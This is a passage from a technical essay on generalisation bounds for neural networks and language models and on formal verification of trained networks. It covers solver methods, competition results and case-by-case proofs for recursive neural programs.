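Training also uses the training examples to choose one network from an enormous number of candidates, so generalisation bounds apply a similar correction to the training score. Leslie Valiant's probably approximately correct (PAC) framework made this kind of guarantee precise in 1984. A rule is approximately correct if its error rate is below some small number, and a learner is probably approximately correct if it finds such a rule with high probability over the random draw of examples.

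For example, suppose a learner chooses from N possible rules and finds one that fits all n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new examples is at most:

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

The threshold learner from the previous section had about a million rules to choose from. According to this formula, about 1,700 random examples would be enough to get the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The same learner needed only 20 queries to find the exact rule when it could choose its examples.

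The formula is much less useful for a neural network. Papazov and colleagues' adder has 8,900 weights. If a computer stores each one in 32 bits, there are 2^284,800 possible networks, and ln N is about 197,000. The researchers trained the adder on 225 worked sums, but it would take almost 200,000 examples to bring the bound below an error rate of 100%, and about 20 million to bring it down to 1%.

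Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. Other classical bounds replace ln N with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs whose labels a class of rules can fit in every possible combination. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) points out that these bounds are also vacuous for overparameterised networks, which have many more weights than training examples. If a class of networks could have fitted any labels, fitting the correct ones isn't much evidence that the chosen network will work on other inputs.

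### How compression makes a bound useful

The calculation above divides the 5% risk equally among all possible networks, but we can give some networks a larger share if we decide the shares before seeing the training data. PAC-Bayes bounds use this idea. In general they cover a learner that returns a distribution over networks, but there is a simpler version for a single network:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ × √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

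- R(h) is the average loss of the trained network h on new examples from the same distribution.
- R̂(h) is its average loss on the training examples.
- Δ is the range of possible losses, which is 1 if we count each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0.
- P(h) is the share we gave to h in advance. The shares of all the possible networks can't add up to more than 1.
- m is the number of independent training examples.
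- δ is the chance that the bound fails.

In a compression bound, P(h) depends on how briefly we can describe the network. We choose a coding scheme in advance and set P(h) to roughly 2^−C for a network that takes C bits to describe. This makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.69 × C, plus a small correction. A network with billions of weights can therefore have a good bound if it compresses into a short enough file.

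Dziugaite and Roy produced an early non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a three-layer network that recognised handwritten digits and had some randomness in its weights. Many later bounds rely on compression. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that these bounds cover the compressed network and may not hold for the original.

Some of the most informative bounds for language models come from *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026). In this kind of training, a model generates answers, a program checks them, and the updates make successful answers more likely. The researchers trained a large set of changes to the roughly four billion weights of Qwen3.5-4B, then trained a much smaller set to imitate the result. The smaller set has 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded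 to one of five values.

The coding scheme treats the original model as given, so only the changes count towards C. For the mathematics model, they take up 7,726 bits, and there were 456,285 training problems. With δ at 5%, the formula gives this penalty:

√((0.69 × 7,726 + 21) / (2 × 456,285)) ≈ 0.077

Before two smaller corrections, the guaranteed accuracy is 7.7 percentage points below the accuracy on the training problems. The corrections widen the gap to about 11 points, because the model's answers are partly random and the researchers estimated its training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems. The first set of changes took about 14,800 times as much space on average as the compressed set. Without the compression, the 7.7-point penalty would have been more than 900 points.

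Zhu and colleagues obtained similar bounds for programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. Across the four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the trained model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The database model had the most training data, 2.5 million examples. Its training reward ranges from −1 to 1. The original model averaged 0.04 and the trained model averaged 0.64, with a guaranteed average of at least 0.56.

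The guarantee requires the original model to be independent of the training problems. Many of these problems came from public datasets, so Qwen3.5-4B could already have been trained on some of them. If it had, P(h) would depend on the data and the bound would no longer follow.

A held-out test usually gives a tighter bound than one based on training data. With 10,000 fresh problems and a model chosen before the test, the upper bound on the true error rate, at 95% confidence, would be only about 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate. Gastpar and colleagues argue that bounds based on training data are still valuable because they can help explain why a learning method works, whereas a test only measures whether it did. But the test is the better choice for someone who just wants a guarantee for one network and has enough spare data.

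Fresh data can also provide a bound for a different distribution. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four models on the other three domains, and in nine of the 12 cases the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's. These bounds included no penalty for the number of bits, because the new problems were not used to choose the model.

### What the bounds for language models cover

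Most bounds for language models concern next-token prediction. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. An average loss of 4.28 bits, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%.

At first, researchers could get non-vacuous bounds only by compressing models so heavily that the models wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) avoided this by counting tokens instead of whole documents as the data points. This made m, the number of data points, much larger, but it required a different theorem because tokens in a document depend on the ones before them. They could then compute non-vacuous bounds for publicly available versions of LLaMA2 that store each weight in about two bits.

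The bounds get worse as the models get larger. At two bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty added to the rate of wrong next-token predictions is about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-weight model and 20 for the 70-billion-weight model. The larger model would have to be much more accurate to make up for the difference. The resulting upper bounds on the error rate were 47.50% for the smaller model and 58.26% for the larger one.

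In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) bounded the gap between loss on training data and loss on new data for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight at every size. Their bound uses how much the loss varies from token to token, which makes its largest term shrink faster. They tested it on the Pythia models, except the largest, with 12 billion weights, which didn't compress properly. The variation in loss and the damage from compression both fell as the models grew, so the bound became tighter.

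Finzi and colleagues also give a rough calculation for a typical model. The training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the bound adds about 1.8. Most of this increase comes from the number of bits needed to describe the model and from an adjustment that keeps each loss finite.

In bits per token, the bounds compare as follows:

| Source | Model | Guaranteed average loss | Loss from guessing |
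|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| Finzi and colleagues | Typical model (rough calculation) | About 5.5 | About 15.6 |

These numbers aren't a ranking, since the models use different vocabularies and training data. Newer bounds aren't always tighter. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives bounds of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for random guessing. With less calibration data, its GPT-2 bound was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

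Even the best of these bounds does not come close to showing that a model has learned a particular rule. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model always gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million. Each of these tokens has a loss of about 20 bits, but together they add only 0.00002 bits to the average. The model could therefore get every sum wrong without noticeably changing any number in the table.

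Another limitation of the token-based bounds is that they only describe what would happen if we drew a new next token for each context in the training data. They don't directly cover new contexts, although Lotfi and colleagues found that an estimate of the bounded quantity closely tracked how well GPT-2 models performed on other tasks.

### Why no bound can be tight for every learner

Compression bounds are useful when the trained network happens to compress well. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for overparameterised learners, no formula can accurately estimate the error rate of every network from the network and its training data.

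Parity rules show why a formula that uses only the network and its training data cannot always estimate the error rate accurately. A parity rule outputs whether an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of its input are 1. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose that two of them, A and B, both fit the training data, and training produces a network that computes A. The network's error rate on random inputs is zero if A is the correct rule and 50% if B is. The formula gives the same estimate in both cases, because the network and the training data are identical. An estimate of 25% has the smallest worst-case error, and it is still off by 25 percentage points either way.

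Gastpar and colleagues quantify Kripke's problem. They show that if a class of rules has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, any estimate of a learner's error rate will be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for a large share of the combinations of learner and distribution. Knowing the training algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem. If the algorithm is good at learning a suitable set of parity rules, no method can estimate its error rate to within 25 percentage points for every distribution.

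This result doesn't apply to an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same rule, because its training set works as a held-out test. Compression bounds also remain valid, though they can be tight for some networks and loose for others. Assumptions about the data or the learner can make a bound tighter. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorem covers.

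*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) makes a related argument about bounds that must hold for every network in a class at once. It gives examples where such bounds fail to explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalize, even when the class contains only networks that gradient descent might choose.

### High scores from the wrong rule

The gap between a good average score and a correct rule also appears in experiments. In 2015 Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU, a network that repeatedly applies the same operation across a grid of numbers. They trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and it made no errors in their tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits.

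In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) looked for inputs on which a Neural GPU would fail. One model they trained multiplied random decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly. It could compute 2 × 2, but it could fail when both 2s had many leading zeros. Only 100 of the 10^200 pairs of 100-digit strings consist of two single digits padded with zeros, so a random test would essentially never include one. The high score was accurate for random inputs but did not reveal this failure.

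Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers to track the state of a finite automaton as it read a string. An automaton takes one step per symbol, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the string has symbols. The researchers proved that transformers can represent shortcuts that compute the right states with few layers. In experiments, transformers also learned shortcuts, which were very accurate on strings like those in training but often failed on strings that were longer or had a different mix of symbols.

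A network trained to compute parity can count the 1s in a string and learn the right answer for each count separately, instead of tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. About 99.8% of random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 ones, so training on them gives the network almost no information about strings with 90 ones. The network could be wrong about every count outside this range and still score about 99.8% on random test strings.

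*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), by the same group, studies an even simpler automaton that needs only one bit of memory. Each string contains instructions to write, ignore or read a bit. When the instruction is to read, the correct answer is the last bit written, so "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read" should produce 1.

The training strings had 512 tokens, and 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The researchers tested the models on strings with 98% or 10% "ignore" instructions. Transformers kept making occasional errors, while a small recurrent network, which updates a memory after every token, made none. Adding the rare kinds of string to the training data worked best of the remedies the researchers tried.

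If the instructions other than "ignore" are split equally between reading and writing, the network has to look back more than 50 instructions for the last write about 0.5% of the time in the training strings, and about 60% of the time in strings with 98% "ignore" instructions. A network can therefore do very well in training without a reliable way to look that far back.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. The models learned one of two methods. Some combined the swaps in groups, while others began by using a simple odd-or-even feature to rule out some of the possible orders. Models that combined swaps in groups tended to generalise better.

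Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. A wrong answer on the original task would be more direct evidence that the model hadn't learned the law, since a model might represent a law without being able to use it for something new. Still, the result shows that accurate predictions of orbits aren't enough to conclude that the model will apply Newton's law to other tasks.

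Most of these failures were accidental, and researchers found them by guessing which inputs might cause trouble. Guessing may not be enough if someone hides a fault, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a model can contain planted behaviour that no efficient test can find.

### When a known distribution is enough

Many uses don't require a network to have learned a fully general rule. A company that wants a model to turn its employees' questions into database queries mainly needs to know how often those queries are right. It can estimate this directly by testing the model on a random sample of the questions. Zhu and colleagues call a version of this approach "verified specialization", which means training a model for one domain and calculating a minimum accuracy before anyone uses it.

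I think this is a reasonable reply when the inputs are stable and individual mistakes don't do too much harm. But the company has to make sure its sample represents how people will use the model. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists the quality and representativeness of data among the main obstacles to certifying machine learning systems.

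This reply is weaker when the required error rate is very low. Airliner systems, for example, generally have to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft.

Small error rates also compound when a system uses the network many times, as they did on sums with many close carries. If a network that passed 10,000 tests has a true error rate at the 0.03% limit, and its errors are independent, its next 10,000 answers have only a 5% chance of all being correct.

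Finally, the people using a network may not choose their inputs at random. Anyone who discovers that an adder fails on long carries can send it only sums with long carries, and its error rate on those will be 100%, however well it did on the test. To rule this out, we'd need a proof that the network is correct on every input in a stated set.

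## Can a solver prove a property of a trained network over every input?

A solver can prove some properties of some networks over every input. It uses the network's weights, so it can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which testing can't do. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem. Given a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, the verifier must show that no input in the set produces an unsafe output. If one does, a good verifier returns it as a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once.

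For the earlier property about photographs, the inputs are all images close to a given photograph, and the unsafe outputs are all labels except the photograph's own.

### One small network by hand

Many verifiers specialise in networks whose activation function is max(0, z), which researchers call a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Here is a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

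Suppose we want to prove that y always stays between 0 and 1. An exact method splits each ReLU into two cases. If its input is negative, the ReLU outputs 0; otherwise it outputs the input unchanged. Once we fix the case for every ReLU, the network becomes a linear formula.

In this network, the input to ReLU(x) is never negative, so only ReLU(x − 1) needs a split:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then y = x − 0 = x, which ranges from 0 to 1.
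- If x is between 1 and 2, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Checking every combination of ReLU cases and finding no violation proves the property. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations, so solvers try to avoid checking them one at a time. Satisfiability solvers treat each choice of case as a true-or-false variable. When some choices contradict each other, the solver records the conflict and never tries that combination again.

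Integer programming solvers use inequalities instead. Let z = x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, and let r be the output of ReLU(z). We can add a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and require that:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ a, and r ≤ z + 1 − a

Setting a = 0 forces r to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces r to equal z. The solver can then search for the largest possible y without anyone listing the cases.

Bound propagation takes much less computation. It passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. As x goes from 0 to 2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges gives a y between −1 and 2. This range is sound because it contains all the true values, but it is too loose to prove the property. For y to reach −1, x would have to be 0 in ReLU(x) and 2 in ReLU(x − 1) at the same time.

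Splitting the input at x = 1 doesn't fix this by itself. On the right half, plain intervals still give a range from 1 − 1 = 0 to 2 − 0 = 2. The verifier also has to track that both ReLUs depend on the same x, so that x − (x − 1) cancels to 1.

One way to do this is with a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a central point plus movements along fixed directions, each by any amount from −1 to 1. On the right half, x = 1.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1. The ReLUs output 1.5 + 0.5e and 0.5 + 0.5e, and subtracting the second from the first cancels the terms in e, leaving exactly 1.

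Another way is to bound each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least s × z, for any slope s from 0 to 1. The upper line gives y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, so y is at least 0. With s = 0, the lower line gives only y ≤ x, which allows y to be as high as 2. With s = 1, it gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. Choosing s = 1 therefore proves the property without splitting.

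### Joining bounds and case splits

Bounding each ReLU with straight lines isn't always enough to prove a property. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) − z equals 0 for every z, but when z lies between −1 and 1, the best choice of lines only proves that the result is between −0.5 and 0.5. Splitting the range at z = 0 and bounding each half separately proves that the result is exactly 0.

Branch and bound combines the two approaches. The verifier first computes bounds on the network's outputs for the whole input set. If the bounds rule out every unsafe output, the property is proved. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating one ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other, and computes new bounds for each part. It drops any part it has proved safe and keeps splitting the rest until no parts are left, it finds a counterexample,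 or it runs out of time.

This can be much faster than checking every combination, because one good bound can eliminate millions of them. The bounds also show that many ReLUs are always active or always inactive over the input set, so the verifier doesn't have to split them.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation but never splits, proved 544 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. It chooses the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent, splits where the bounds are too loose, and sometimes uses integer programming on smaller networks.

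### What solvers have proved

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks used to advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers describing the situation as input. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced an exact solver, Reluplex, and used it on these networks. One property they wanted was that the network should advise turning right if another aircraft approaches from the left.

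According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The main track of the competition had 3,373 problems, and the winner settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. These are some of its results:

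| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets a condition across a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one pixel and all of them change | 18 of 18 |
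| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network in this table was easier to verify than the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on how much the network's internal behaviour can vary over the input set. If only one pixel can change, most of a large network's ReLUs may stay either active or inactive across the whole set.

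Transformers are also harder because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then applies a curved function to the result. Case splits can't reduce this to a finite number of linear formulas, so a verifier has to keep approximating. To keep the problem manageable, the benchmark uses models with only two or three layers and replaces one of the usual components with a simpler one. It also excludes images that a basic method could already settle, so the 61.5% score is for harder problems rather than typical images.

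Verifiers can handle much larger networks if few inputs vary. Another benchmark combines a network that generates road scenes with one that estimates the distance to a vehicle. Some of these networks are vision transformers, and the largest has 68 million weights, but each takes only five numbers as input. The winning verifier settled 20 of 21 problems.

For language models, the results are more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. These bounds cover where the layers attend when the input changes slightly, but not which token the model outputs.

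### Can we trust the solver?

A verifier may have bugs, so the competition includes problems with known answers and problems with counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall and had no such failures.

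One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers. I would treat this result with caution. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so the competition would probably not detect a false claim. ACT also had ten answers rejected on other benchmarks.

Another problem is that verifiers often treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the results. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, accept that a tool may be sound only for idealised arithmetic, but insist that it must state this limitation clearly. The competition now checks each counterexample by running the network in a fixed software environment. It has no equivalent check for claims that a property holds, although the organisers eventually want solvers to output proofs that another program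 can check.

### How hard the problem is in general

Katz and colleagues also proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose each variable is 0 for false or 1 for true, and one condition in the puzzle is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". A single ReLU can detect when this condition fails:

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

This outputs 1 if x₂ is true and the other two are false, and 0 otherwise. The network can have one such ReLU for each condition and add their outputs. It must also reject inputs between 0 and 1. It can do this with ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

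If we ask a verifier to prove that these two totals are never both 0, any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle. So a verifier that was fast on every network could quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, including many scheduling and planning problems that computer scientists have no fast general method for.

Checking a proposed counterexample is much easier than finding one. Given whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its input through, a linear solver can quickly determine whether any input fits that pattern and produces an unsafe output. Finding a counterexample is therefore no harder than the hardest problems whose solutions we can check quickly. It is also as hard as any of them, which makes it NP-complete.

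These results are about the worst case, and solvers can be much faster on particular problems. ACAS Xu networks have about 2 × 10^90 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, yet the competition's winning tool settled many of the problems on them in about two seconds. The competition also included 100 networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

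Even very simple behaviour can take a lot of computation to prove. Suppose a network adds together 30 copies of the formula ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) − z, each with its own z. The output is always 0. With the straight-line bounds from earlier, each copy that we haven't split adds 0.5 to the upper bound. To prove that the total is below 0.4, we'd have to split all 30 copies, which creates 2^30 cases, or about a billion. A solver could avoid this by treating the copies separately, but most networks don't separate so neatly.

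Recurrent networks, which update a memory after each symbol, raise a further problem because their inputs can have any length. Albarghouthi explains that we can unroll such a network into an ordinary one for any particular length. But a proof for 10 symbols doesn't cover strings of 11, and no finite number of these proofs covers every length.

No general method can verify every recurrent network on inputs of every length. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program if their arithmetic is exact. For any program, we could therefore build a network that outputs a special symbol only when the program stops. A verifier that could always determine whether the symbol ever appears would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. Jorge Pérez and colleagues later showed that transformers can also simulate any program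 if they have exact arithmetic and can keep generating tokens.

Real networks have limited precision, and language models have a maximum input length, so in principle we could test every input. But GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try all of them. It argues that verifiers should instead work on input sets with a compact description, such as all the strings that a finite automaton accepts.

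### Robustness is not correctness

Most of the image benchmarks test robustness, meaning that the output stays the same under small changes to a chosen input. That output may still be wrong, and the two vision transformers in the competition labelled only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly.

Researchers often count only the images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove that small changes don't change the label. One image classifier in the competition report labeled 83.54% of the 10,000 test images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label stayed correct under every change of up to 2/255 per pixel for only 66.04%. This result combines proof and testing, because each proof covers infinitely many images around one photograph, while the 66.04% only estimates the rate for new photographs.

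To prove that a network is correct over a whole input space, we need a standard that gives the right answer for every input. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, got one by modelling the world that produces the inputs. Their network estimates a camera's position from an image of a road. It's easy to calculate the image from the camera's position, but no one can write down a simple formula for the position from the pixels.

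In their model, the camera can be up to 40 units to either side of the centre line and can turn up to 60 degrees in either direction. A unit represents about 5 centimetres. Their algorithm, Tiler, works as follows:

1. It divides all the possible camera positions into small rectangles, or tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees.
2. For each tile, it records the range of correct answers. One tile might cover offsets from 10.0 to 10.1.
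3. It calculates the range of brightness that each pixel could have for any camera position in the tile. Together, these ranges form a box that contains every possible image from that tile.
4. It uses an integer programming solver to find the lowest and highest answers the network could give for any image in the box.
5. It calculates the largest possible gap between these answers and the correct ones.

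Suppose the solver finds that the network's answers for that tile lie between 9.8 and 10.5. The largest possible error is 0.5, because the network could answer 10.5 when the true offset is 10.0. The tiles cover every position, so the largest error across all the tiles bounds the whole model's error.

Tiler proved that the network's error is at most 12.66 units (about 63 centimetres) in offset and 7.13 degrees in angle. For 99% of camera positions, the bound on the offset error was below 2.65 units. The researchers also found real errors as large as 9.12 units in offset and 4.08 degrees in angle, so real errors account for most of the worst-case bound on the offset error.

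I think Tiler is one of the clearest examples of what a proof of correctness for a neural network could look like. It also provides a test that an ordinary network lacks, for whether the proof covers a given input. If a new image falls inside one of Tiler's boxes, the network's answer must lie in the range that the solver calculated for that box. Otherwise, the proof doesn't apply. The test isn't perfect, because the boxes also contain some images that the camera could never take.

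The main limitation is that the number of tiles grows very quickly with the number of variables. With two variables, Tiler needed 960,000 tiles and about 15 hours on 40 processors. Adding a third variable with 1,000 possible values, such as the height of the camera, would increase the time to about 20 months if each tile took just as long. Bigger tiles don't necessarily save time, because each one leaves more ReLUs undecided. The proof also assumes that its model of the scene is accurate, but the model has no shadows, rain or other cars.

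### What if we can't specify the task?

The most common objection to this approach, raised earlier, is that most of the tasks we use neural networks for have no complete specification. Tiler's method doesn't remove this objection, since we can model a camera above an empty road but not every photograph of a cat. But checking a partial property can still reveal serious mistakes.

Finding counterexamples to 47 of the ACAS Xu properties didn't require a complete definition of good collision avoidance. In other cases, we know how an output should change even if we don't know exactly what it should be. For example, if a database uses a network to estimate how many records match a query, the estimate shouldn't fall when the query becomes broader. The competition had 194 problems about networks used in computer systems, including some of this kind, and the winner proved the property in every one.

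Partial properties are harder to write for language. One benchmark uses small classifiers that could recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, or asks for medical advice. A separate model turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. The designers generate different wordings of the sentence and draw the smallest box that contains the points for all of them. The property is that every point in the box gets the same label as the original sentence.

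The winner proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of these counterexamples might never come up in practice, because a point in a box doesn't necessarily correspond to any sentence. A new wording of the question might also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

For a network that adds, one partial property is that swapping the two numbers never changes the answer. The competition's new specification format can express this because it allows a property to compare several runs of a network. But a network that always answers 0 would pass this check, as would one that computes Kripke's "quus".

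The objection doesn't apply to addition, which has a complete specification. The difficulty is proving that the network meets that specification for numbers of every length.

### Checking a network and checking a rule

If the rule is explicit, we can often verify it by model checking, which Urban and Miné describe as an exhaustive search through a system with finitely many states. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1980s, and companies such as Intel have used it to check hardware. For the three-state automaton that checks written sums, it takes only 3,000 checks, because each column contains three digits and so has 1,000 possible values, each of which must be checked in all three states.

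Like model checking, branch and bound on a neural network covers every case and produces counterexamples that people can examine. Unrolling a recurrent network to a fixed length closely resembles bounded model checking, which explores a program for a fixed number of steps. Both can find errors within the limit but cannot prove that there are none beyond it.

The size of the rule a network has learned doesn't determine how hard the network is to verify. A competition benchmark called ReLUSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify, because more of its ReLUs switch between active and inactive within the input set.

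Automata can also be larger than necessary, but a standard procedure reduces any finite automaton to the smallest one that accepts the same strings. We can then check that one instead. We have no practical equivalent for neural networks.

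## Can a network be built so that its learned rule can be checked case by case?

To verify an ordinary network, a solver has to find which cases to split the problem into, and there may be far too many to check. We can instead design the network so that it only encounters a limited number of situations, train it by gradient descent, and then run it once in each situation.

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) trained networks whose learned rules could be checked case by case on four tasks, including column addition and quicksort. They proved that these networks give the right answer on valid inputs of every length. As far as they knew, no one had proved this for a neural program before.

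### A controller that calls programs

Cai and colleagues started from a design that Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015). The trained network, called the controller, chooses which small program to run next instead of writing out an answer. A person adding on paper similarly chooses between writing a digit, carrying a 1 and moving to the next column. Reed and de Freitas's network learned 21 programs.

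At each step, the controller receives the name of the current program, that program's arguments and the few symbols that pointers select from a scratch pad. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that program, and the probability that the current program has finished. Ordinary code runs the primitive programs, each of which writes a symbol or moves a pointer.

The controller is a recurrent network, so it also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. When one program calls another, ordinary code saves the caller's hidden state on a stack and resets the hidden state to zero. When the second program returns, the code restores the saved state.

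For addition, the scratch pad has four rows, which hold the two numbers, the carries and the answer. The program ADD calls ADD1, which adds the current column, and then LSHIFT, which moves the pointers one column to the left. In the original version, ADD repeats these two calls until no digits are left. ADD's hidden state carries over from column to column, so at the thousandth column it depends on all the earlier ones, and the only way to find out what the controller will do at that column is to run it that far.

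Cai and colleagues changed the examples that they trained the controller on. In their version, ADD calls ADD1 and LSHIFT once, and then calls itself. Here is how it adds 109 and 101:

1. The first call receives 9 and 1, writes 0, carries 1, moves left and calls ADD.
2. The second call starts with a hidden state of zero. It receives 0, 0 and the carry, writes 1, moves left and calls ADD.
3. The third call receives 1 and 1, writes 2, moves left and calls ADD.
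4. The fourth call finds no digits and returns, leaving 210.

The hidden state in each call contains no information about how many columns came before, so the controller would do the same thing if the same digits and carry came up a thousand columns later.

### Why finitely many cases are enough

The proof compares the trained network, M, with a reference program, P, that performs the task correctly. V is the set of all the input sequences that the controller could receive within a single call while P solves a valid problem. The theorem is:

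for every sequence i in V, M(i) = P(i)

In other words, after any of these sequences, the network's next step is the same as the reference program's.

To see why this covers whole problems, suppose M and P start with the same scratch pad and have taken the same steps so far. Their scratch pads are still the same, so the inputs the controller has received in the current call form a sequence in V. By the theorem, M's next step matches P's. The same argument applies to every later step, so M and P never diverge, however long the problem is.

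Without recursion, V contains longer and longer sequences as the numbers grow, so no one could test them all. With recursion, each call to ADD takes a limited number of steps and involves a limited set of symbols, which makes V finite. We can then prove the theorem by running the network on every sequence in V. This doesn't require a solver, and it accounts for the network's actual rounding errors, provided the network is later used on the same hardware and software.

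Constructing V is the hard part. It must include every sequence that can occur, because the network might do anything on one that is left out. It should also exclude sequences that can't occur, because the reference program may have no correct next step for them. Cai and colleagues derive V from the reference program. They begin with everything the controller could observe at the start of a problem, then work out how each step of P could change those observations. When P calls a subprogram, they use a table of what the controller could observe before and after the call, which they update as they find new possibilities.

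They then choose a verification set, a set of problems that together make P produce every sequence in V. The network passes if it takes the same steps as P on all of these problems.

### Proving addition with 20,181 sums

The tests have to cover every possible pair of neighbouring columns, because LSHIFT moves the pointers one at a time. While it runs, the controller receives some symbols from the old column and some from the new one, so testing the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry isn't enough.

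The verification set for addition has 20,181 sums, assuming that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros. We can reproduce this total by counting three kinds of case:

- If there is another column to the left, the current column has 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, and the next column has another 100 pairs. This gives 100 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 cases.
- If the current column is the last one, neither digit can be zero, which gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 cases.
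- Single-digit sums can include zeros. There are 19 pairs with at least one zero, and no carry.

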